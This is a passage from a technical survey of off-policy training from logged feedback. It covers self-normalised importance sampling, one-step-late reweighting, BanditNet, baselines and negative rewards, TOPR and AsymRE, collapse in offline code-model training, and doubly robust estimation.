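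These experiments only partly resemble the problem with human logs, because their models kept writing new answers and mostly had automatic checks. Arnal et al., in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a basic policy-gradient algorithm improves the policy if the number subtracted from the rewards is below the expected reward. They conclude that training on another policy's outputs works better when it relies more on successes than on failures. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that when training penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, shifting all the rewards by a constant can act as pessimism, making the new model cautious about outputs that the log barely covers.

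*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) cautions that the basic algorithm may not find the best policy from arbitrary data, and proposes actively weighting the samples. For requests like x2, staying close to the old model preserves a bad answer.

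## Self-normalisation and its own failure

In the IPS and DPM objectives, every record adds its own term to a sum, so making the poor answer y2 more likely costs nothing elsewhere. Self-normalisation, also called reweighting, divides the sum by the total of the weights. If πᵢ is the new model's probability for logged output i, μᵢ its propensity and wᵢ = πᵢ/μᵢ its weight, the self-normalised IPS estimate is

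V̂ = Σ wᵢ δᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For a deterministic log, every propensity is 1, which gives reweighted DPM:

V̂ = Σ πᵢ δᵢ / Σ πᵢ.

Both are weighted averages of the logged rewards, so a record that gains weight takes influence from the others. A small increase in wᵢ changes the estimate at the rate (δᵢ − V̂)/Σw, which is negative for any reward below the current estimate. On the two-row log, both objectives now favour dropping y2:

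| Policy | Reweighted DPM | Self-normalised IPS |
|---|---|---|
| y1 and y2 both certain | (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 | (1.8 + 1)/(2 + 10) ≈ 0.23 |
| y1 certain, y2 never | 0.9/1 = 0.9 | 1.8/2 = 0.9 |

The self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the logged rewards, unlike the plain IPS estimate of 1.4. Adding a constant to every rating adds the same constant to every policy's estimate, so shifting the rating scale doesn't change how the policies rank.

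### Bias and variance

Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is random, makes the estimate biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's reward, whatever the new policy would do. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. For the earlier candidate that gives more long answers and has a true value of 0.75, the estimate is too low by about 0.33/n on average, or 0.003 with 100 records.

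In return, the estimate varies much less. Suppose the log of 1,000 answers contains 220 long ones instead of the expected 200. Plain IPS then gives 0.81, while self-normalised IPS gives 0.76 because the extra long answers also raise the total weight. Over many such logs, the standard error falls from 0.038 to 0.008. The gain can be far larger when the weights are extreme. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 123.80 without normalisation and 0.24 with it in one simulated robot task. However, Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that on large logs, subtracting the best constant from the rewards does at least as well as self-normalisation.

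These guarantees hold only if the logging policy gives every output some probability. On a deterministic log, reweighted DPM estimates the average reward on the requests where the new model gives the same output as the old one. A model that keeps y1 but answers x2 with the worthless w scores 0.9, although its true value is 0.45.

Swaminathan and Joachims repeated their four multi-label experiments with the self-normalised estimator. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per test item.

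| Dataset | Plain IPS, positive rewards | Self-normalised, positive rewards | Self-normalised, negative rewards | Trained on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Yeast | 4.52 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.83 |
| TMC | 2.15 | 2.07 | 2.08 | 1.19 |
| LYRL | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Negative rewards had made plain IPS perform very badly, with 17.31 wrong labels on TMC, but they made almost no difference with self-normalisation. The average weight stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 on all four datasets. Normalisation alone was not enough. All these runs also penalised uncertain estimates, and without that penalty the self-normalised classifier got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy.

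### Theorem 2

Lawrence and colleagues prove that the self-normalised objectives have their own degenerate optimum. Both reach their maximum when at least one output with the highest reward in the log has nonzero probability and every output with a lower reward has zero probability.

The proof follows from the fact that the estimate is a weighted average. Let pᵢ = wᵢ/Σw be each record's share of the total weight. The shares add up to 1, so

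V̂ = Σ pᵢ δᵢ ≤ δ_max,

where δ_max is the highest logged reward. The two sides are equal only if records with lower rewards have no share at all. The size of the remaining weights doesn't matter, because it cancels in the division.

In the example, a policy that gives y1 a probability of 0.01 and never gives y2 scores 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, the same as a policy that always answers x1 with y1. If the first policy's other answers are all worthless, its true value is 0.0045.

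The theorem's consequences are most severe when ratings are finely graded. If one translation in a log of 1,000 earned 0.96 and the other 999 earned 0.95, the objective is highest when the model assigns zero probability to all 999. Lawrence and colleagues use this degeneracy to explain why reweighted DPM gained only less than one BLEU point in their translation experiments.

Gradient training does not have to end at the worst of these optima. Suppose, as before, that the model has one adjustable number per input and starts with 50% for y1 and 10% for y2. If it follows the gradient of reweighted DPM in small steps, y1 reaches 72% by the time y2 has fallen to 1%. But the estimate is already 0.889 at that point, so making y1 more likely would raise it very little, even though the model still gives some other answer to x1 28% of the time.

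### Where the freed probability goes

When y2 falls from 10% to 1%, the other answers to x2 gain nine percentage points in total. Neither the excellent z nor the worthless w is in the log, so the objective is the same whichever of them gets that probability. Lawrence and colleagues warn that the new model can therefore end up worse than the one that produced the log.

This can happen even when the logged answer was fairly good. Suppose y2 had earned 0.6 instead of 0.1. A model that replaces y2 with w raises its estimated value from 0.75 to 0.9, while its true value falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Normalisation makes y1 and y2 compete, although they answer different requests and no user ever chose between them. If x2 is a difficult sentence, 0.6 may be the best any system can achieve.

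Competition makes more sense among several answers to the same prompt, which recent training methods for language models can sample. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the weight of each correct answer by the total weight of the correct answers in its group. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes GEPO, a method that divides an answer's probability by an estimate of the expected probability over its group. Most logs have only one answer per prompt, so that answer's share of its group is always 1.

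Lawrence and colleagues suggest stopping training before it reaches the degenerate state. As with plain DPM, this requires validation data with known good answers. Early stopping limits how much probability moves, but doesn't control which outputs it moves to.

### Why small batches are a problem

Large neural networks learn from minibatches, which are small random samples of the training data. Plain IPS works with minibatches because its gradient is an average over records, so a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. But the self-normalised gradient depends on the total weight of the whole log, which changes with every update.

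Normalising within each batch is a poor substitute. In a batch of one, the probability cancels and the model learns nothing. In a batch of two bad answers rated 0.1 and 0.2, training raises the probability of the one rated 0.2. Lawrence and colleagues used batches of 10,000 or 30,000 sentences for their translation system, which had only 12 or 14 adjustable weights. Batches of that size are far too large for a large neural network.

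Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) prove in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* that no rule that looks at one record at a time can give an unbiased estimate of this gradient. Under such a rule, swapping one record for another would change the sum of the contributions by the same amount whatever else was in the log. But an answer rated 0.5 should become more likely if the current estimate is 0.3 and less likely if it is 0.7, and that estimate depends on the other records.

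### The one-step-late update

Lawrence and Riezler compute the normaliser less often than they update the model. Their method, which they call one-step-late reweighting, works as follows:

1. Run the current model over the whole log and store the average probability S′ that it gives to the logged outputs.
2. Take a minibatch, average δᵢπᵢ over its records, and divide the result by S′.
3. Update the model to increase this quantity, treating S′ as a fixed number.
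4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many minibatches, then recompute S′.

The name comes from an older family of statistical algorithms that evaluate part of a formula with the previous round's parameters. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that the method gives up the formal justification for self-normalisation, but write that it keeps all the desired properties.

Because S′ is fixed during an update, dividing by it multiplies the ordinary DPM gradient by a positive number and leaves its direction unchanged. With the starting probabilities of 50% and 10%, S′ is 0.3, so updates are initially about 3.3 times as large as under DPM. The probability of y2 still rises, whereas full self-normalisation would lower it. As the logged outputs become more likely, S′ grows and the updates shrink, so the method behaves more like a changing learning rate than like competition between records. Kreutzer and colleagues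 nevertheless present it as a way to implement self-normalisation, which they say discourages increases in the probability of low-reward outputs.

### The semantic-parsing experiment

Lawrence and Riezler tested the one-step-late update on their OpenStreetMap parser. Few people can write the database queries the parser produces, and checking the final answers is often impractical too. For example, checking the answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" would mean verifying a count of 951 hotels in the database.

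They therefore translated each query into a short list of plain statements, of eight possible types, about details such as the town, the kind of place and the type of question. A person marked each statement "Yes" or "No". In one example, the question asked about towns north of Heidelberg, but the parser produced a query for towns to the south. The form showed the direction as a separate item. Users could point at an unfamiliar label to see an explanation from the OpenStreetMap wiki.

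Only one person judged each of the 995 queries, to imitate a real log. Judgements took 16.4 seconds on average, and 728 took less than 10 seconds. The whole log took about four and a half hours of human work.

The form also shows which part of a query is wrong. A script traced each statement back to the tokens behind it and gave those tokens a reward of 1, or 0 if the person had marked the statement wrong. Training then maximised

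(1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ log π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, earlier tokens),

where δᵢⱼ is the reward of token j in query i. If a query has the right town but the wrong kind of place, the model still learns from the town.

Lawrence and Riezler built the larger simulated log by comparing the parser's queries with the correct ones. Each token in the parser's query was scored 1 if the correct query had the same token in the same position. The original parser, trained on 2,000 questions with correct queries, had an F1 score of 57.45. The table shows the gains over that score, averaged over three runs.

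| Training method | Human log | Simulated log |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on fully correct queries only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| DPM | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| DPM, one-step-late | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token-level rewards | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token-level rewards, one-step-late | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The most useful baseline is training only on the fully correct queries, since any developer could do that without a special objective. This baseline used 531 queries from the human log and 46% of the simulated log. On the human log, only token-level rewards with one-step-late reweighting did significantly better than the baseline. On the simulated log, both methods with token-level rewards significantly beat it, but neither version of DPM on whole queries did. So most of the evidence favours token-level feedback, which let the parser learn from partly wrong queries.

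The evidence for reweighting is weaker. Reweighting improved DPM significantly on the simulated log but not on the human one. Adding it to token-level rewards gained 0.33 points on the human log and 0.56 on the simulated log, but neither difference was significant.

Lawrence and Riezler also varied how often they recomputed S′ on the simulated log. Computing it once at the start gave a score of 63.82, almost the same as the 63.85 without reweighting. Recomputing it once per pass through the data gave 64.26, and four times per pass gave 64.41. Recomputing it after every minibatch would have added about 5.5 hours per pass. Why the periodic updates helped is unclear, because their optimiser, ADADELTA, largely compensates for changes in the overall size of the gradient.

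This experiment could not show whether one-step-late reweighting stops training from reinforcing bad answers. The rewards were all 0 or 1, so wrong queries and wrong tokens had no effect on training with or without the reweighting.

Lawrence and Riezler also examined the test questions that the original parser got wrong and the best model trained on the human log got right. In 90% of them, the new model had corrected a database label, while only 4% involved the structure of the query. For example, when asked for the closest florist in Manchester, the original parser searched for retail land and the new model searched for florists' shops. The method therefore mostly taught the parser vocabulary, which is easy to judge piece by piece. A chatbot's answer to a request for advice is harder to divide into statements that a person can mark right or wrong.

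### BanditNet

BanditNet, the method that Joachims and colleagues propose, keeps the competition between records and still works with minibatches. Write F for the average weighted reward and S for the average weight, so that the self-normalised estimate is F/S. Suppose the best policy has an average weight of S\*. Among all policies with that average weight, the denominator is the same, so the best policy is the one with the largest F. A Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for optimising under a constraint, turns this into maximising

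F − λ(S − S\*) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(δᵢ − λ) + λS\*.

The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is ordinary IPS with λ subtracted from every reward, so its gradient is again an average over records. The developer does not know the right λ in advance, so they train a model with each of several values, compute F/S for each model over the whole log, and keep the model with the highest F/S.

On the two-row log, any λ between 0.1 and 0.9 drives the probability of y1 to 1 and that of y2 to 0. A smaller λ drives both to 1, as in Theorem 1, and a larger one drives both to 0. At exactly 0.9, the term for y1 is zero whatever its probability, which is the degenerate case of Theorem 2. The exact self-normalised optimum also implies λ = 0.9, because λ equals the estimate there. A less exact choice, such as 0.5, clearly pushes the probability of y1 up.

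Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The logging policy guessed the wrong category about 49% of the time, and the log recorded only whether each guess was right. The trained network's error rate ranged from 13% to 8.2%, depending on the log's size. With enough records, it matched a network trained on the correct labels of 50,000 images.

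With a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the best results came from subtracting between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting 1, which makes correct guesses worth 0 and wrong ones −1, produced a network worse than the logging policy. Joachims and colleagues also considered subtracting the trained policy's own average reward, here around 0.9, but this was far outside the range that worked, probably because, as in the two-row log, subtracting that much means training barely reinforces correct guesses. Subtracting 0 is plain IPS, which already works well with rewards of 1 and 0. The experiment therefore shows that searching for the right amount to subtract can correct a badly chosen reward scale, but it is weaker evidence about graded ratings.

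The search can also bring back the degeneracy. With a flexible model and finely graded ratings, a λ just below the top reward gives the highest F/S, but it discards nearly everything except the top-rated outputs. Joachims and colleagues recommend rejecting any solution whose average weight is too far from 1, which in their experiment meant outside 0.974 to 1.026. The policy that gives y1 a probability of 0.01 has an average weight of 0.01 and would fail this check. The check isn't possible with a deterministic log, because the average probability of its outputs has no known correct value.

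Searching may not be the best way to choose the constant. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) calculated it directly from the logged data to make the gradient less noisy. Their method trained better policies than BanditNet in simulated recommendation tasks.

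## Baselines and negative rewards

Subtracting a reference reward, called a baseline, from every rating discourages y2 more directly. The two ratings in the small log average 0.5. With that as the baseline, y1 gets 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and y2 gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Because y2's reward is now negative, training makes y2 less likely.

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest subtracting the running average of all rewards so far, including the current one. On a tiny log, the results depend on the order of the ratings. If y1 comes first, it gets 0 and y2 gets −0.4. If y2 comes first, it gets 0 and y1 gets +0.4. After a few thousand ratings the average hardly moves, so the order stops mattering.

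### Why a baseline changes the result off-policy

The pushes from a baseline cancel on average when the samples are fresh, so the baseline affects only the noise, but they do not cancel when the samples come from a log. In the earlier case where a model gives y2, z and w a probability of 1/3 each, DPM raised the score of y2 by 0.022. With a baseline of 0.5, it lowers that score by 0.089 and raises the scores of z and w by 0.044 each, although one of those two answers is excellent and the other is worthless.

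Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, derive the general effect for training on the reward-weighted log-probability. Apart from a constant, subtracting c from every reward adds

c × KL(μ‖π), where KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(y|x) log[ μ(y|x)/π(y|x) ],

to the objective that training maximises. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one moves away. A positive c therefore pays the new model for differing from the old one, and a negative c pays it for imitation. If training starts from a copy of the old model, the baseline has no average effect on the first update, but its influence grows as the two models diverge.

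Full importance weights would make the baseline harmless again, provided that the old model has some chance of showing every output the new one might produce. But these weights become extremely large for long texts.

### Penalties without a stopping point

With DPM, the penalty on y2 fades as y2 becomes rare, because the update is proportional to y2's probability. With the log-probability, the penalty doesn't fade. It contributes −0.4 × log π(y2|x2) to the objective, a term that rises without limit as y2's probability approaches zero. Each tenfold reduction in that probability adds 0.92 to the objective, so cutting y2 from one in a million to one in ten million, which no user would notice, adds more than raising y1 from 50% to certainty, which adds only 0.28.

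The pushes also become unequal. If each input has one adjustable number, the log-odds of its logged answer, the size of the push on that number is the size of the adjusted reward times 1 − π. For y1, the push shrinks from 0.2 at a probability of 50% to 0.04 at 90%. For y2, it approaches its maximum of 0.4 as y2 becomes rarer. Training on fresh samples mostly avoids this problem, because a model that rarely writes y2 is rarely penalised for it. With a log, the model is penalised for the same record of y2 on every pass, even if it would now rarely write that answer.

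In a neural network, the parameters that produce y2 also produce other answers, so lowering y2's probability without limit eventually damages those answers too. *ASymPO* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance in methods that subtract the average reward of a group of answers. The adjusted rewards add up to zero, but their effects on the loss balance only while the model stays close to the one that wrote the answers. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, found that failures dominated training on outdated answers, partly because models write longer answers to hard problems and so produce more tokens to penalise. Their method adjusts its clipping limits at each update until tokens from successful answers contribute a chosen share of the loss.

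As with self-normalisation, the log does not determine which answer replaces the bad one. Suppose a model answers x2 with the worthless w 50% of the time, the excellent z 40% and the bad y2 10%, and trains only on the penalty for y2. Because of the softmax, each update raises the scores of w and z in proportion to their current probabilities. By the time y2 has fallen to 1%, w has risen to about 61% and z has fallen to 38%. If training continues, w approaches certainty. If z had started out more likely than w, z would have approached certainty instead.

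### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The tapered version by Le Roux and colleagues, TOPR, treats good and bad answers differently. If R is the reward after subtracting any baseline, the update for a logged answer is

R × ∇ log π(y|x) if R is zero or positive,

min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1) × R × ∇ log π(y|x) if R is negative.

Training pushes a good answer up as strongly as supervised training would, even if the new model currently gives it a low probability. The push against a bad answer weakens once the new model is less likely to write it than the old model was. The table shows the push on the log-odds of y2, which had a propensity of 0.1.

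| Probability of y2 | Log-probability | DPM | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.36 | −0.036 | −0.36 |
| 1% | −0.40 | −0.004 | −0.04 |
| 0.1% | −0.40 | −0.0004 | −0.004 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has an upper limit. It would have no upper limit if the weight on bad answers had any floor above zero. On a deterministic log with every propensity set to 1, the weight for a bad answer is π(y|x), so TOPR combines supervised training on good answers with DPM on bad ones.

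The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and two sets of math problems. For GSM8K (school arithmetic), the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. For MATH (competition problems), it wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The model then trained for one pass over the stored solutions, without a KL penalty.

On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but its performance then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO, a standard method that stops learning from an answer once its probability has changed by a set proportion, made little progress. DPO, which can lower the probability of preferred answers, did better but fell well short of TOPR. Training with TOPR on correct solutions alone was stable, but the resulting model was much less accurate than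 one trained on all the solutions, so the incorrect ones contained useful information. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues then used the baseline to change how much the correct solutions counted. If a share p of the solutions is correct, a baseline of c gives them an effective share of

p(1 − c) / [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) ].

Accuracy was highest when the effective share was about 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the stored solutions were actually correct. In the half-correct set, this meant a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the average reward of 0. Subtracting that baseline leaves a correct solution with a reward of at most 0.4 and a wrong one with −1.6 or lower.

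The result also held when they changed the data instead of the baseline. Over several training rounds, each with new solutions, they kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when solutions were chosen at random. This helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

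### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal et al. reach nearly the opposite advice about baselines, because their method has no taper. Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) maximises

E[ (r(x, y) − V) × log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from μ,

where V is the baseline. They work out exactly where training ends for a model with a separate adjustable score for every answer. Let V^μ be the old model's average reward. If V is below V^μ, the final probability of an answer is

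π(y) = max( μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0 ) / (V^μ − V),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose an old model gives a decent answer worth 0.6 to 70% of requests, an excellent one worth 1 to 10%, and a worthless one to 20%. Its average reward is 0.52.

| Baseline | Decent | Excellent | Worthless | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 74% | 13% | 13% | 0.57 |
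| 0 | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 0.52 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

With a very low baseline, the model mostly copies the log. Once the baseline reaches the old model's average, the policy suddenly collapses onto the answer with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V), which here is the decent answer because it is so common. Above that point, the result depends on where training starts. With any baseline below the average, the trained policy beats the old model's 0.52, as the proof guarantees.

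Keeping some variety matters most when the new model can write more answers. If the model trained with a baseline of 0.4 produces the next log and the developer repeats the process, the excellent answer's share grows from 17% to 38% and then to 64%. If the model instead collapses onto the decent answer, later logs never contain the excellent one. Arnal et al. observed the same sudden loss of variety in a simulation with 100 options and an average logged reward of 0.54, and 40 further rounds of training did not reverse it.

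They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1. A copy of the model, updated only every 250 training steps, wrote eight answers to each problem, and the baseline was their average reward plus an adjustment. All seven runs without an adjustment collapsed, while an adjustment of −0.1 made training more stable. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached the average from below, so a developer has an incentive to set it close to the level at which training collapsed.

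Separate evidence that AsymRE beats standard training is modest. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares it with GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored nine points higher than GRPO on one benchmark and more than four points lower on each of two others.

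### A lower baseline as training towards the log

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* splits AsymRE into ordinary REINFORCE and a term for imitating the older model's answers. Cao and colleagues explain why the extra imitation can help when the log covers only some of the possible answers.

They start from a reward with a KL penalty,

R_π(y) = R(y) − β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ],

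where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, R_π is the same for every answer. Suppose z earns 0.8, y2 earns 0.1, and the reference model finds them equally likely. With β = 0.35 and no other answers, the best policy chooses z 88% of the time. The penalty then costs z about 0.20 and credits y2 with about 0.50, so both end up at 0.60. Subtracting the average leaves zero for each, and training stops, however often each answer appears in the log. The KL penalty therefore supplies the missing limit on how far training pushes y2 down.

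Cao and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of updates, only two kinds can leave the best policy unchanged. One uses importance weights for whole texts, and the other combines a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the best achievable value of the penalised reward. The average penalised reward over the log equals this baseline when the policy is the best one.

But the second method compares only logged answers with each other. If the model halves the probabilities of both z and y2 and gives the rest to an answer w that is missing from the log, R_π rises equally for z and y2. They still match, so the training loss is still zero. Lowering the baseline by a small amount δ breaks this tie. The update becomes

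(update with the average as baseline) + δ × E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from μ.

The added term is ordinary supervised training on the logged answers. It pulls probability back from w, which is why the shift acts as pessimism.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with six successive choices, each worth +1 or −1. The old policy chose the worse option 3% of the time, and the log contained 128 groups of eight complete sequences. They measured how far the trained policy fell short of the best possible policy.

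| Reduction in the baseline (δ) | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 |
| 0.0039 | 0.0027 |
| 0.0387 (the value from their theory) | 0.00024 |
| 0.309 | 0.0041 |
| 3.87 | 0.043 |
| Copying the log | 0.057 |

Without the reduction, the policy averaged 0.85 choices per sequence that never appeared in the log at that point. More data did not fix this. When the old policy chose the worse option only 0.1% of the time, the shortfall stayed near 1.5 even with a million groups.

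The reduction helps only if the log covers the choices that the best policy makes. In a version where the best policy often made choices that the old policy almost never tried, the shortfall was 0.769 with the reduction and 0.782 without it. The theory also assumes that each choice has a fixed consequence, which is true of adding a token to a text but not of sending a message to a person, who may reply in many ways. Its guarantee for the reduced baseline requires another mathematical condition, which may not hold for models that generate text token by token.

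### Collapse in offline training of code models

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained code models on a fixed log of programs written by people. They took 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from a public dataset called CodeNet, with at most 20 submissions per problem. The rewards came from the recorded test results:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
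| Passed all tests | +1 |
| Failed tests | −0.1 |
| Ran out of time or crashed | −0.5 |
| Did not compile | −1 |

Anand and colleagues trained on groups of four programs for the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect program in each group. From each program's reward, they subtracted a baseline equal to the average reward of the other three. In a group with rewards of 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1, the program with −0.1 fails its tests but gets an adjusted reward of +0.07, so training slightly reinforces it. They then rescaled the adjusted rewards within each group and multiplied them by the programs' log-probabilities. The objective has no importance weights or KL penalty, and nothing in it limits how strongly programs with negative adjusted rewards are penalized.

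The table shows the share of problems each model solved on its first attempt in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model | Before training | Best | Best epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 4 | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 2 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 5 | 57% |
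| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 4 | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 1 | 0% |

The early gains were large, and training took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on a single GPU. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to write a complete program, because before training Qwen 0.5B repeated the task and then produced unrelated words. But training for all ten epochs would have destroyed four of the six models and erased most of the gain in a fifth model.

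Anand and colleagues looked for signs that could warn of a collapse. The variance of the adjusted rewards gave no warning because it stayed constant throughout. The variance of the log-probabilities that the model gave to the logged tokens was more informative. It stayed below 0.12 at very low learning rates, but reached 3,224 and 4,095 in two runs that collapsed to 0%. Such high variance would be expected if training keeps pushing some tokens towards zero probability.

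The variance is an imperfect warning sign because it also rose in the runs that improved most, and models whose variance stayed low generally learned little. The developer has to stop training at an intermediate variance, and the right level differed between models. Replacing the submissions partway through training also helped. Qwen 0.5B reached 42% in one run, then 46% after further training on different submissions to the same problems.

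### Penalties based on human ratings

The penalty is unlimited because of the logarithm, so the problem arises equally when people provide the rewards. The recommended settings are less likely to carry over to human ratings. In nearly all of these experiments, a program could check whether an answer was right, and each problem came with several answers. When training made a wrong solution less likely, correct solutions to the same problem were often available to take its place. A user log usually has only one rated answer per request, so if that answer is bad, the log contains no better answer to replace it.

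The baselines that Arnal et al. and Cao and colleagues use also fail when each request has only one logged answer, because the average reward over a group of one is that answer's own reward. If the baseline is lowered by 0.1, y1, with a reward of 0.9, gets 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, and y2, with a reward of 0.1, gets 0.1 − 0 = +0.1. Training then imitates the logged answers regardless of their ratings.

Using a single average for the whole log as the baseline keeps the ratings relevant, but it doesn't separate bad answers from difficult requests. Arnal et al. note that the critical value of the baseline differs for each prompt. In the two-row log, the average logged reward for x2 is 0.1, so an overall baseline of 0.5 is far above the point at which their theory predicts a collapse. The same is true of every request whose answers typically score below the overall average. Predicting a separate average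 for each request would help, but a prediction that is too high penalises a good answer.

Human rating scales also lack a natural zero. On a five-star scale mapped onto 0 to 1, four stars become 0.75. If generous users bring the average to 0.8, subtracting that average as a baseline gives a four-star answer a reward of −0.05. With an untapered log-probability objective, even this small penalty keeps pushing the probability of an answer that someone liked towards zero. A mistaken low rating does the same to an excellent answer, whereas the push from a mistaken high rating fades as the answer becomes likely.

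With a log of human ratings, a tapered penalty is therefore much safer than an unlimited one, and it is better to set the baseline low enough that only clearly bad answers fall below it. The best level is hard to determine from the log alone. Measuring log-probability variance would not be enough, since a model can switch smoothly from a bad answer to a worse one without any sign of numerical problems. The developer therefore needs people to rate some of the new model's answers.

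## Reward models, doubly robust estimation and pessimism

A baseline can make the bad answer y2 less likely, but it cannot control whether the freed probability goes to the excellent z or the worthless w, because neither is in the log. A reward model can do this if its predictions are good. It learns from the logged ratings to predict a reward δ̂(x, y) for any output, including outputs no user has seen.

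The reward model bases its predictions on similar examples in the log. If users liked "bench" in other sentences about parks, the model will probably give a high score to a new translation that uses it. If nothing in the log resembles z or w, their scores are guesses.

With a reward model, a developer can estimate the value of any policy without importance weights:

V̂_model(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σ_y π(y|xᵢ) δ̂(xᵢ, y).

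This estimate varies little from one log to another, but it contains all of the reward model's errors. For example, the earlier candidate that gives the long answer 70% of the time has a true value of 0.75. With a crude reward model that predicts 0.5 for every answer, the estimate is 0.5, however many ratings there are.

### Correcting the predictions with logged ratings

Doubly robust estimation adds a correction from the log:

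V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ Σ_y π(y|xᵢ) δ̂(xᵢ, y) + wᵢ(δᵢ − δ̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)) ].

The new term is the gap between the actual rating and the predicted one, multiplied by the IPS weight. In the example, the 800 short answers earned 0.1 less than the crude model predicted and the 200 long ones earned 0.4 more, so the correction is

(800 × 0.375 × (−0.1) + 200 × 3.5 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.25.

Adding this to 0.5 gives the true value, 0.75.

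To see why this works in general, fix an input and average the correction over outputs drawn from the logging policy:

Σ μ × (π/μ) × (r − δ̂) = Σ π r − Σ π δ̂.

Adding the model-based estimate, Σ π δ̂, gives Σ π r, the true value. The reward model cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model's predictions are very inaccurate. As with IPS, this requires correct propensities, full support and a policy chosen in advance. The developer must also fit the reward model on separate records.

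Good predictions reduce the noise because the weights multiply the small gaps between actual and predicted rewards instead of whole rewards. When the log happened to contain 220 long answers instead of 200, plain IPS gave 0.81. The doubly robust estimate from the same log is 0.76, using a reward model that predicts 0.5 for short answers and 0.8 for long ones.

The name refers to a second advantage. If the operator recorded the propensities wrongly, as μ̂ instead of μ, the bias is

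Σ π × (r − δ̂) × (μ/μ̂ − 1).

The doubly robust estimate has zero bias if either the propensities or the reward model's predictions are right. If every propensity is recorded as 0.2 when it is really 0.25, IPS overestimates the value by 25%, while the doubly robust estimate is off by only a quarter of the reward model's average error.

The guarantee lapses when the old model always shows the same answer. For every answer it never shows, μ is zero and no correction ever arrives. The bias is then

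Σ π × (δ̂ − r), summed over the unlogged outputs.

With δ̂ = 0, this is the bias of IPS on a deterministic log. The reward model replaces IPS's assumption that unseen answers are worthless with a prediction of their reward, which helps only if the prediction is closer to the truth.

### The doubly controlled objective

Lawrence and colleagues adapted this estimate for training on deterministic logs. Their doubly controlled objective (DC) sets every propensity to 1 and normalises the weights in the correction:

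V̂_DC(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ (δᵢ − δ̂ᵢ) π̄ᵢ + Σ_y δ̂(xᵢ, y) π(y|xᵢ) ],

where δ̂ᵢ is the prediction for the logged output and π̄ᵢ is its probability divided by the average probability of all logged outputs.

A variant, ĉDC, multiplies every prediction by a constant:

ĉ = Cov(δ, δ̂)/Var(δ̂).

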